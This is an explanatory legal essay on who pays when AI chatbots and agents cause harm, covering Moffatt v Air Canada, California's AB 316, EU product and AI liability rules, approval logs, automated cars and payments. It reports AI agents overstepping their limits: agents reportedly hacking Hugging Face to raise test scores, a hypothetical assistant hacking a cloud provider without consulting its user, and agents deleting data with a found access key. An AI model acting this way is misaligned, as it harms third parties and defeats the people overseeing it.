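In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot gave.

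The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

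The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information that Moffatt relied on. Unlike an AI agent, it did not act on its own. Still, the tribunal held Air Canada liable even though nobody there had reviewed the answer. It based liability on negligence, not on the error alone, so a company with good evidence of testing and monitoring might have done better.

California has put part of this reasoning into law. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

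The bill that the California Legislature received in January 2025 contained the ban but did not mention other defences. The final text expressly preserves them. A defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault means the share of blame that belongs to each party. If the storage firm were in California, its arguments would probably fare as follows:

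| The firm's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The AI agent deleted the folder by itself, so we are not responsible." | Barred |
| "A fault at the storage provider had already destroyed the records." | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| "Nobody could have expected this tool to cause this type of harm." | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The product maker told us that the tool could not reach client folders." | Allowed, as evidence of someone else's fault |
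| "The client kept no copy." | Allowed, if it shows that the client was partly at fault |

The first and third arguments can sound alike, and a good lawyer will try to present the first as the third. The third requires evidence of what a reasonable firm could have expected, whereas the first treats the AI agent as an independent wrongdoer. Software is presumably not a "person or entity" either, so a jury could not assign it a share of the fault, although some mock jurors did so in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

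AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a claim, so the client would still have to prove that the firm was careless or find another basis for liability. The statute doesn't mention approval, and the firm cannot defend itself by showing that no one clicked to approve the act.

No published ruling appears to have applied AB 316 yet, though at least one lawsuit invokes it. On 29 September 2026 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. LASST is seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its AI agents from accessing computers without authorisation, not damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

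LASST's lawsuit may be a poor test of AB 316. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST relies on the staff time and money it says it had to divert to deal with the hack. Its claim is also based on California's anti-hacking law, which mostly covers people who act "knowingly". AB 316 stops OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defence, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening. A negligence claim would avoid this problem because it requires only that OpenAI should have taken more care.

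### Alice and the midnight booking

IMDA's working group considered an invented case to find out where negligence law might fail. Alice uses an AI assistant made by Company Y. Y's terms warn that the assistant may take unexpected actions, and they make users responsible for those actions. Alice keeps her contact and card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before making purchases or opening sensitive data that she has not authorised.

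One day Alice tells the assistant to sign up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight Z is down for maintenance, so the assistant cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers, although Z has industry-standard security. The attack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The assistant wrote in its reasoning that it would normally have consulted Alice about such a step, but that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

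Z and its customers would struggle at every stage of a negligence claim:

1. **Duty of care.** Harm to them was foreseeable, but Singapore law also requires a sufficiently close relationship. Company Y had no dealings with them, and a court may hesitate to make it owe a duty to everyone its product might affect.
2. **Breach.** The model developer should have trained the model to follow instructions and avoid crime, and Company Y should have tested the assistant and provided ways for users to supervise it. Both may have done so. The supplier of the browser tool provided one that worked correctly. Alice did more than most "reasonable non-technical users" would, and requiring her to watch the assistant constantly would defeat its purpose.
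3. **Causation.** The assistant's reasoning suggests that it would have ignored even better instructions from Alice. But such reasoning is not always a faithful account of why a model acted, and the cause could lie in the model's training, Company Y's design or the combination of the two.
4. **Remoteness.** A court might regard hacking as such an abnormal escalation from booking a class that the loss was not a foreseeable type of harm.

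The fourth obstacle is probably smaller now than when IMDA published its paper in May 2026. According to the LASST complaint, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later to get data that would improve their test scores. Those were experimental models running without some of the usual safeguards, so Company Y could argue that its own product is different. But a developer can no longer easily say that nobody would expect an AI agent to hack a third party to finish a task.

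The second obstacle is harder to overcome. If everyone took reasonable care and the assistant still hacked Z, negligence law leaves the loss with Z and its customers. The working group did not agree on who should bear that loss. Members suggested considering how clearly each company had disclosed the risks, who benefited from the assistant, whether relying on it was reasonable, and whether anyone had insurance.

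Under one form of strict liability that the group discussed, Z could claim from any of several designated companies, such as the model developer or Company Y, without proving that any of them was careless. Those companies would then argue about how much each should pay. Z would still have to show that the assistant caused its loss, which it might do fairly easily with the logs. The law would also need to limit liability, and members suggested capping damages, covering only high-risk or consumer uses, or excluding victims who were too many steps from the original act. The last option might protect Z but exclude its customers, who suffered only because criminals later used their leaked data.

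### For and against strict liability

The case for strict liability is easiest to see when everyone was careful. Someone has to bear the loss, and Z's customers neither chose the assistant nor gained anything from it. Company Y did both, and can include the expected cost of accidents in its price. Strict liability also spares victims from having to investigate training data and program code, which they may be unable to afford. Some members of the working group thought that a claimant might find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong inside a model. Others replied that courts often deal with difficult technical evidence. Even so, a victim who lost €5,000 will not spend €50,000 on experts to provide that evidence.

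Strict liability would also remove negligence law's incentive not to investigate an AI agent's failures. A company that investigates them makes future failures more foreseeable, and so makes itself easier to sue. If it is liable whether or not a failure was foreseeable, it has more reason to investigate.

Opponents point out that the law has traditionally reserved strict liability for defective products and unusually dangerous activities. The English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) made a mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members of the working group thought an AI agent departing from its instructions resembled the escaping water, while others doubted that AI agents are dangerous enough for the comparison. A general-purpose AI agent could harm almost anyone with a computer, whereas a reservoir can flood only the land below it. A small company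 might stay out of the market because it could not insure against such widespread harm.

The most persuasive objection to strict liability is that it would be unfair to hold firms to a stricter standard for AI agents than for people. An employer is not liable for negligence when a careful clerk makes an unavoidable mistake, but strict liability would make the employer pay if an AI agent made the same mistake. Firms might then keep using clerks for jobs that AI agents could do with fewer accidents. A narrower rule could avoid this by making a firm liable only when its AI agent does something that would be careless if a human employee did it. This is close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose. Under that rule, Company Y would have to pay Z whatever precautions Y had taken, because no careful human assistant would hack a server to book a class.

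Members also worried that strict liability would treat developers who invest in safety the same as those who do not. This objection is weaker, because safer developers should have fewer accidents to pay for. But it has some force if the law requires one company to pay first and that company cannot recover its money from whoever was careless.

American courts are already considering strict liability for some AI software. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida found it plausible that the chatbot service Character.AI was a product under strict liability law, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The mother of a boy who had died by suicide brought the case. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Neither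 decision established liability, and both concern harm to people. American product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses, so a business that has lost only data could struggle to recover damages.

### The deletion that nobody checked

The client's most obvious argument is that the firm is liable because its employee was careless to switch off the checks while the AI agent could reach client records. The firm can't avoid liability by saying that nobody predicted this particular deletion, because lost data is a foreseeable type of harm whenever software can delete files.

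Causation is a more serious problem, because the client must show that the checks would probably have saved the bookings. If the employee had switched off a human prompt, the firm could reply that people approve most dangerous commands anyway, as Anthropic's testers did. The client would do better if the missing check was an automated evaluator, since Anthropic's evaluator stopped most of the same commands, though evaluators do much worse on vaguely worded tasks like "tidy up the storage". A court might also believe that this employee would have recognised the client's name. Even so, the firm's argument has the perverse result of making a safeguard legally safer to switch off the less effective it is.

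The client can avoid this difficulty by relying on the firm's other decisions. If the firm had kept the AI agent out of client folders, it could not have deleted the bookings. If the firm had kept deleted files for thirty days, it could have restored the bookings. Both precautions are cheap, and neither depends on an employee reading a prompt. Unless the firm had a good reason for omitting them, the client should win its negligence claim and recover the €100,000, less any reduction for the client's failure to keep its own copy. The firm could then seek a contribution from the product maker if, for example, the product had let the employee switch off every check without a clear warning.

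Suppose instead that the firm had taken both precautions and tested the AI agent thoroughly, but the agent found a forgotten access key, as an agent at PocketOS reportedly did, and used it to delete the bookings and the spare copies. If nobody could reasonably have known about the key, the firm was probably not negligent. The client would bear the loss unless the product maker was careless or the firm's contract promised more than reasonable care. Strict liability would move the €100,000 loss to the firm, which chose to use the agent and saved money by doing so.

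## European liability law, logs and the burden of proof

The client's claim depends on records that the client doesn't hold. The firm knows which settings the employee chose, the product maker knows how the program handled them, and either may have kept no log. Because the client has to prove its case, a missing record normally helps the defendant. European officials and lawmakers have been trying to change this since 2019, with mixed success.

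### Logging by design

The European Commission asked the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies to review liability law. The group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), proposed a duty of "logging by design". Producers would have to equip their technology to record how it operates if people would typically need that record to establish whether one of the technology's risks had caused a harm. The duty would apply only where logging was proportionate, given its cost, the size of the risk, other sources of the same information and the rights of other people.

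If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have helped to prove. Suppose the storage product keeps no record of its checks, and the client alleges that the employee had switched the checks off. The court would presume that he had, unless the firm could disprove it. If the firm had to pay the client €100,000 because of this presumption, it could recover the money from the product maker, which had failed to provide the logging and could most easily have done so.

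This presumption would not establish how much the client lost, because an approval log couldn't show that. It would also help little when a log exists but omits an action, since the client would first have to discover the omission.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also set out two rules that do not depend on who approved the harmful act. The first covers products with several suppliers. For example, suppose two companies supply an AI agent and its evaluator as a single unit. If the client can prove that one of them caused the loss in a way that creates liability, but cannot prove which one, both would be liable for the whole sum. Under the second rule, a firm that uses autonomous technology for work a human assistant would otherwise do should have the same liability as an employer has for that assistant.

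### Liability according to control

The experts wanted strict liability for technology that operates in public and could cause significant harm, such as delivery robots. It would fall on the *operator*, the person who controls the risk and benefits from the technology. A company that keeps redesigning and supporting a system from a distance could be an operator too. If there were two operators, the one with more control over the risk would be strictly liable.

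In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that took up this idea and included a draft law for the Commission to propose. The draft made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. It presumed that operators of other systems were at fault unless they proved that they had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. They could not avoid liability by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, a defence that California banned five years later.

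Parliament defined control broadly, as any action that influences how the system operates and so how much risk it creates for others. Under this definition, an employee who clicks "approve" exercises some control, but so do a manager who decides which folders the AI agent can reach and a vendor that changes the evaluator through an update. Operators would be jointly liable to the victim and would then divide the loss according to their degrees of control. The draft also let an operator use the system's data to prove that the victim was partly at fault, and let the victim use the same data in the claim.

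An approval record would have been relevant evidence under these rules, but not decisive. The scheme's weakness is that control has no unit of measurement. A vendor could add prompts to make its customers appear to have more control, then argue for a smaller share of the loss.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission did not adopt Parliament's draft. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that left fault-based liability to national law but made some facts easier to prove. (A directive tells EU member states what their laws must achieve, and each state then passes its own law.)

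Article 3 dealt with evidence about high-risk AI systems, as defined in the EU's AI Act. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and some that perform safety functions in regulated products. A victim with a plausible claim could ask a court to order the provider or user of such a system to disclose or preserve relevant evidence. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could try to rebut this.

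Article 4 dealt with causation. A court would presume that the defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did, or failed to do, if three conditions were met:

1. The defendant had breached a duty of care intended to prevent this kind of damage. The claimant could prove the breach, or the court could presume it under Article 3.
2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output.
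3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

This might have helped with the hardest part of the client's negligence claim, showing that the checks would have saved the bookings if the employee had left them on. A court that treated the AI agent and its checks as one system could have presumed that they would have. But tidying cloud storage isn't a high-risk use, so the client could not have used Article 3, and Article 4 would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

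Human involvement could have mattered a great deal, because a recital (an explanatory note at the start of an EU law) excluded damage caused by a person's own assessment and action when the AI system had only given advice. The Commission reasoned that a victim can trace such damage to a human in the usual way. The exclusion would have covered a doctor who prescribes a drug after reading an AI system's suggestion. An employee who clicks "approve" before the AI agent deletes a folder is harder to classify. If the click counted as the human decision, the client would have lost the presumption, however little the employee understood. Courts would have had to separate real decisions from token ones, as they do under the GDPR.

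Some critics thought the proposal did too little for victims, who still had to prove that somebody was at fault unless they could get a presumption by first winning a disclosure order. The law professor Philipp Hacker called the approach "half-hearted" in the title of a 2023 article. Businesses objected to another layer of rules alongside the AI Act and a new law on defective products.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive, but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Socialist and Green members want it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member,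 replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, disagrees because its fines punish companies without compensating anyone. He is right about compensation, since the client gets nothing from a fine that the product maker pays to a regulator.

The withdrawal matters particularly to business victims, because the proposal would have covered companies' claims for any kind of loss that national law recognised. The Product Liability Directive, which did become law, is much narrower.

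### Who can use the Product Liability Directive

The new directive replaces one from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the European Union corrected this in May. An AI agent that went on sale in 2025 stays under the old rules unless it is later changed so substantially that courts treat it as a new product.

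Software now counts as a product under the directive, even when customers use it over the internet, and the recitals in the text agreed by the European Parliament treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that such a company would not have to compensate customers for money the AI agent lost. Purely financial loss does not create a claim under the directive, so Sebastian Heyneman could not use it to recover the price of an unwanted sponsorship.

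The client with the deleted bookings has no claim under the directive, for two reasons. The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, and the client is a company. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner used them privately as well. A self-employed guesthouse owner is a natural person but would still have no claim, because the bookings are professional data. Either could still sue under contract or negligence law, which the directive does not affect.

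The law also leaves a gap for accidents during testing, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing experimental models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) introduces the renewed debate, which includes harm of this kind. Stanciuc reports that the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

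### The family photographs

Suppose the firm also stores files for private customers, and its AI agent deletes a folder of family photographs belonging to one of them, Ines. She pays €1,800 to a data-recovery company, which retrieves most of the photographs. The directive covers the destruction of private data and the cost of restoring it, with no minimum amount. It covers her distress only if national law compensates people for that kind of loss. If the firm had restored the photographs from a backup for free, she might have no claim.

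Ines would sue the product's maker, since the firm only used the product. If the maker is outside the EU, she could also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The maker's terms of use cannot remove her claim.

She must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, and the directive lists several, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to learn, the needs of its users and its compliance with safety rules. Approval by a human or an evaluator is not on the list. The approval record can still be useful evidence about several things that are:

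- **The employee confirmed the deletion.** The record may show that the prompt named the folder but did not mention that the deletion was permanent. That is evidence about the design. The maker should also expect some users to approve without reading, because most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.
- **An evaluator passed it.** If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider its failure to do so. This fits an evaluator sold separately. An evaluator that came with the storage product is more like the guard on a saw, so its mistake is evidence about the safety of the whole product.
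- **Nobody checked it.** The record may show whether the employee had to click through a serious warning to turn the checks off, or whether the product started with no checks.

The maker could not reduce Ines's compensation by arguing that the employee was careless, because Article 13 protects a victim from a reduction when a third party's act contributed to the damage. If Ines had used the AI agent at home and clicked "approve" herself, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation because of her own fault. Even if the prompt, the click and the lost photographs were identical, the result could depend on whether the person who clicked was also the victim. A log entry marked "human-confirmed" would not show that unless it identified the approver.

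### What Ines can get and what the court can presume

Once Ines has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the product maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form people can understand, which matters when the evidence consists of very long program logs.

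This duty applies to the defendant. If the approval log is on the firm's computers and Ines has sued only the maker, the directive does not give her access to it. She would have to rely on national procedure, her contract or her rights over personal data.

The directive then offers five presumptions, all of which the maker can rebut.

| What Ines establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
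| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this risk | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

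The third presumption fits Ines's case less well than that of a bottle that explodes on the table, because an AI agent that deletes folders nobody has opened for a year may be working as its maker intended. The fifth seems more promising, because the court can take into account that she may be unable to explain why a language model chose her folder, even with the full log. She would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as similar complaints from other customers.

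A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Software makers will often be unable to do this, because a product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its software, its updates or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update in March made the evaluator more lenient towards deletions, the maker could not avoid liability by proving that the version it first sold was stricter.

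The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available during that period. This would be hard to argue if customers had already reported wrong deletions. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted to abolish this defence for new digital technology.

### Differences between countries

Ines's rights also depend on where she sues, because many countries are late in passing the laws that the EU directive requires. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had passed them: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, in time for the 9 December deadline (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a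 bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

If Austria missed the deadline to implement the directive, Ines could not normally use the directive itself to sue another private party. An Austrian court would have to apply existing Austrian law and interpret it as closely to the directive as it could. If that was not enough, she might have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

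The national laws also differ on evidence. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that Denmark's draft would let a court order a company to compile a new document from information it already has. A Danish judge could order the maker to turn its logs into a timeline of what the product showed the employee and when the employee clicked. Finland's draft would let the court decide only how the company presents existing evidence, and it excludes fines for refusing. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", so claimants there may get the fifth presumption more easily. Courts may have to decide whether this wording is allowed, since states generally can't make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient.

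### Logs and oversight under the AI Act

The Product Liability Directive helps victims obtain records but does not require anyone to create them. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer.

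Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These are general conditions for good oversight, and the Act does not require a person to approve every action.

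One provision of the Act comes much closer to a rule on approval status. For most uses of systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The system's log must identify the people who checked the result. A legislature can therefore require both human confirmation and a record of it for a particular kind of decision, but the Act does not make liability for a mistake depend on that confirmation.

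These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 Parliament approved changes intended to help companies comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

After those dates, a breach could help an injured person's claim. For example, an AI system that ranks emergency calls, which is a high-risk use, might give a heart attack low priority and leave the patient with lasting damage. If the provider had left the dispatcher no way to change the ranking, the patient could argue that the system broke a mandatory safety rule and that the court should presume a defect. A recital to the Product Liability Directive says that the same presumption can apply when a product lacks legally required logging.

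A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but usually no later than ten years after the product went on sale. The AI Act may allow a deployer to delete its logs after six months, even if a victim will need them as evidence two years later.

These duties don't help Ines, because an AI agent that tidies storage is not high-risk. If the agent never recorded approvals, its maker has no approval log to disclose and has broken no logging rule. Under the experts' proposal, the missing log could have counted against the maker if logging was proportionate. The final directive put less emphasis on creating evidence and more on disclosing it, and a company that keeps few records has less to disclose. Ines could still argue that the lack of a log makes her case excessively difficult to prove, but the directive does not guarantee that a court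 would agree.

### Lost logs in American courts

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have preserved information for a current or expected lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about a missing log.

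The judge can go further only after finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. Even gross carelessness is not enough. After finding intent, the judge may presume that the log was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume it, or decide the case against that party. Federal judges adopted this rule in 2015, partly because companies had been keeping enormous amounts of data for fear of being punished for an innocent loss.

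The three approaches give different results for the approval log in Ines's case:

| What happened to the log | Expert group's proposal | Product Liability Directive | Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product never kept one | Presumption against the defendant, if logging was proportionate | No automatic presumption, unless the law required logging | No sanction, because nothing was lost |
| The maker lost it by accident before anyone expected a claim | Presumption against the defendant | Unclear, because the log is no longer at the maker's disposal | No sanction |
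| The maker destroyed it to defeat her claim | Presumption against the defendant | Unclear, though a court is likely to be unsympathetic | The court may presume that the log was unfavourable |
| The maker has it but refuses to produce it | Presumption against the defendant | The court presumes a defect | Other rules punish the refusal |

The second row describes a case like Zhao's example, in which a firm lost an hour of its server's log while moving it to new storage. The experts' proposal is harsh on such a firm, but the firm could still offer other evidence that a person had approved the email. The American rule protects the honest firm but disadvantages a victim who had no control over the storage. Since the firm can back up its logs and the victim cannot, the experts' approach seems fairer, at least for short, inexpensive records such as approvals.

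Rule 37(e) also lets companies keep logs for only a short time. A maker could delete every approval record after thirty days if no other law required it to keep them and it had no reason to expect a claim. Ines might not look for her photographs until Christmas, eight months after they were deleted.

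## Cars and payments, where a record of control already decides who pays

If an automated car had injured Ines in Germany, a record of who was driving would still exist eight months later. Section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act requires cars with automated driving functions to store the time and their position when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system develops a technical fault. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The German motoring club ADAC points out in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* that lawmakers have not settled where these data should be stored or how people entitled to them can get access.

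### Who was driving

A German driver may look away from the road while the system drives, but must take over promptly when the system signals. Suppose the signal comes at 10:41:07 and the car hits a cyclist at 10:41:09. The record shows that the driver had two seconds to take over, but not whether that was enough time. German law presumes that the driver was at fault, and the driver can use the record to rebut that presumption.

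The cyclist hardly needs the record, because the car's *keeper*, usually its owner, is strictly liable up to fixed limits whether a person or the system was driving. Insurance is compulsory, and the cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. The record matters mainly to the driver, and to an insurer that wants to recover its money from the carmaker.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, requires a standard log called the *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD). It records when the driving system starts, when and why it stops (for example, because the driver braked or turned the wheel), when it prompts the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Kleemann and Arzt (2023), in *Vertrauenswürdige IT für autonome Kfz*, discuss this recorder alongside the *event data recorder*, which stores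 facts about the crash itself, such as speed. Investigators may need both, because a record that the system was driving doesn't show whether it drove badly.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes criminal liability depend on the same distinction. A *user-in-charge* is a person who sits in an authorised car, in a position to control it, while it drives itself. That person generally commits no offence, such as speeding or dangerous driving, through the way the car drives. They remain responsible for other things, such as having insurance. If the car signals them to take over and they don't, they lose this protection when the time allowed runs out. The company that obtained the car's authorisation answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

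### The insurer pays first

The 2024 Act protects the user-in-charge from prosecution, and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The person behind the wheel can also claim for their own injuries, unless the accident was wholly their fault for letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have. The insurer can recover its money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer.

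The record of who was driving matters more to an injured cyclist in Britain than to one in Germany. In Britain, the cyclist need only show that the car caused the accident if it was driving itself, but must prove carelessness if a person was driving. The same insurer will normally pay in both cases, so the cyclist at least knows whom to sue.

IMDA's working group considered a similar arrangement for AI agents, but expected it would be hard to choose who pays first. The choice was easy for cars because the law already required every car on the road to have an insurer.

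### Benavides v. Tesla

These laws work best when either the person or the system is clearly driving. Many cars have driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road, and the law still treats the driver as driving.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

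Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. A log that could record only "driver" or "system" would not have shown this, because Autopilot was on while McGee was pressing the pedal.

The two sides also fought over the record itself. The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which their own expert recovered from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and hadn't believed the data were there. Even if it acts in good faith, a defendant that designs the recorder and receives the data is a poor custodian of the evidence.

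In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), leaving 67% for McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. Under Florida law a defendant generally pays only its own share, so the victims could not collect McGee's share from Tesla. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

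Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Calculated on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that cap would be about $128 million.

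The verdict may be overturned, but it suggests that a record of control may not settle who pays. Everyone agreed that McGee was supposed to be watching the road, and the jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to the company that designed the system he was relying on. An employee who clicks "approve" on an AI agent's action is in a similar position. Even if the log shows that the employee was in charge, a court can still consider what the product led them to expect.

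### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Payment law divides losses according to whether the payer authorised the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If a thief uses someone's card, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50, or the whole loss if they were grossly negligent.

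A bank's records usually show that someone used the right card and code. Under PSD2, this record is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. The bank must first prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and suffered no technical failure. Even then, a court can believe the customer. This is a useful precedent for approval records because the record counts as evidence but does not automatically settle the case, and the burden of proof falls on the company that keeps it.

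Consent is harder to identify when software chooses the purchase. Suppose Omar gives an AI agent his card details and asks it to buy running shoes for less than €120. It buys a pair for €400. Omar consented to a purchase, but not to this one. The law firm Ashurst notes that EU and UK payment rules recognise commercial agents who act for a payer, but were not written with AI in that role in mind. Nydia Remolina, a law professor in Singapore, examines when such payments are authorised in *Agentic Payments*, and IMDA cites her analysis on AI agents that depart from their instructions or carry them out in an unexpected way. A court can treat an AI agent's act as carrying out the user's intention while the agent follows instructions, but once it departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the payment.

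One PSD2 rule might help Omar even if he did authorise the payment. A payer can recover a payment made through the seller if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. Legislators had bills such as hotel charges in mind, but the rule fits an AI agent acting on a loose instruction quite well. It would not help if the agent bought the wrong shoes for €110, because it covers only unexpectedly high amounts.

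American law is less generous to consumers. A transfer from a bank account is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But a consumer who gives someone a card or password bears the loss if that person spends more than they were allowed to, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The CBA, a trade group for American consumer banks, warns that consumers may therefore be liable for their AI agents' mistakes. One could object that the rule covers giving access to a "person", and software isn't one, although the company behind it is. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin considers the dispute between user and bank largely settled against the user, and expects the serious disputes to be between users and the platforms that pay on their behalf.

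A separate rule for credit cards caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders will pay nothing for fraud. Neither protection helps much if the cardholder gave the AI agent the card, because the agent's purchases may not count as unauthorised.

Reform of payment rules is slow. *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) describes how AI purchases strain British payment rules built around human decision-makers. In July 2026 the British government asked whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for AI agents (Ashfords, *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*). The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a regulation that will apply from 2027 or 2028, according to The Fine Print's *It's... PSD3 Time! Well, Almost* (2026).

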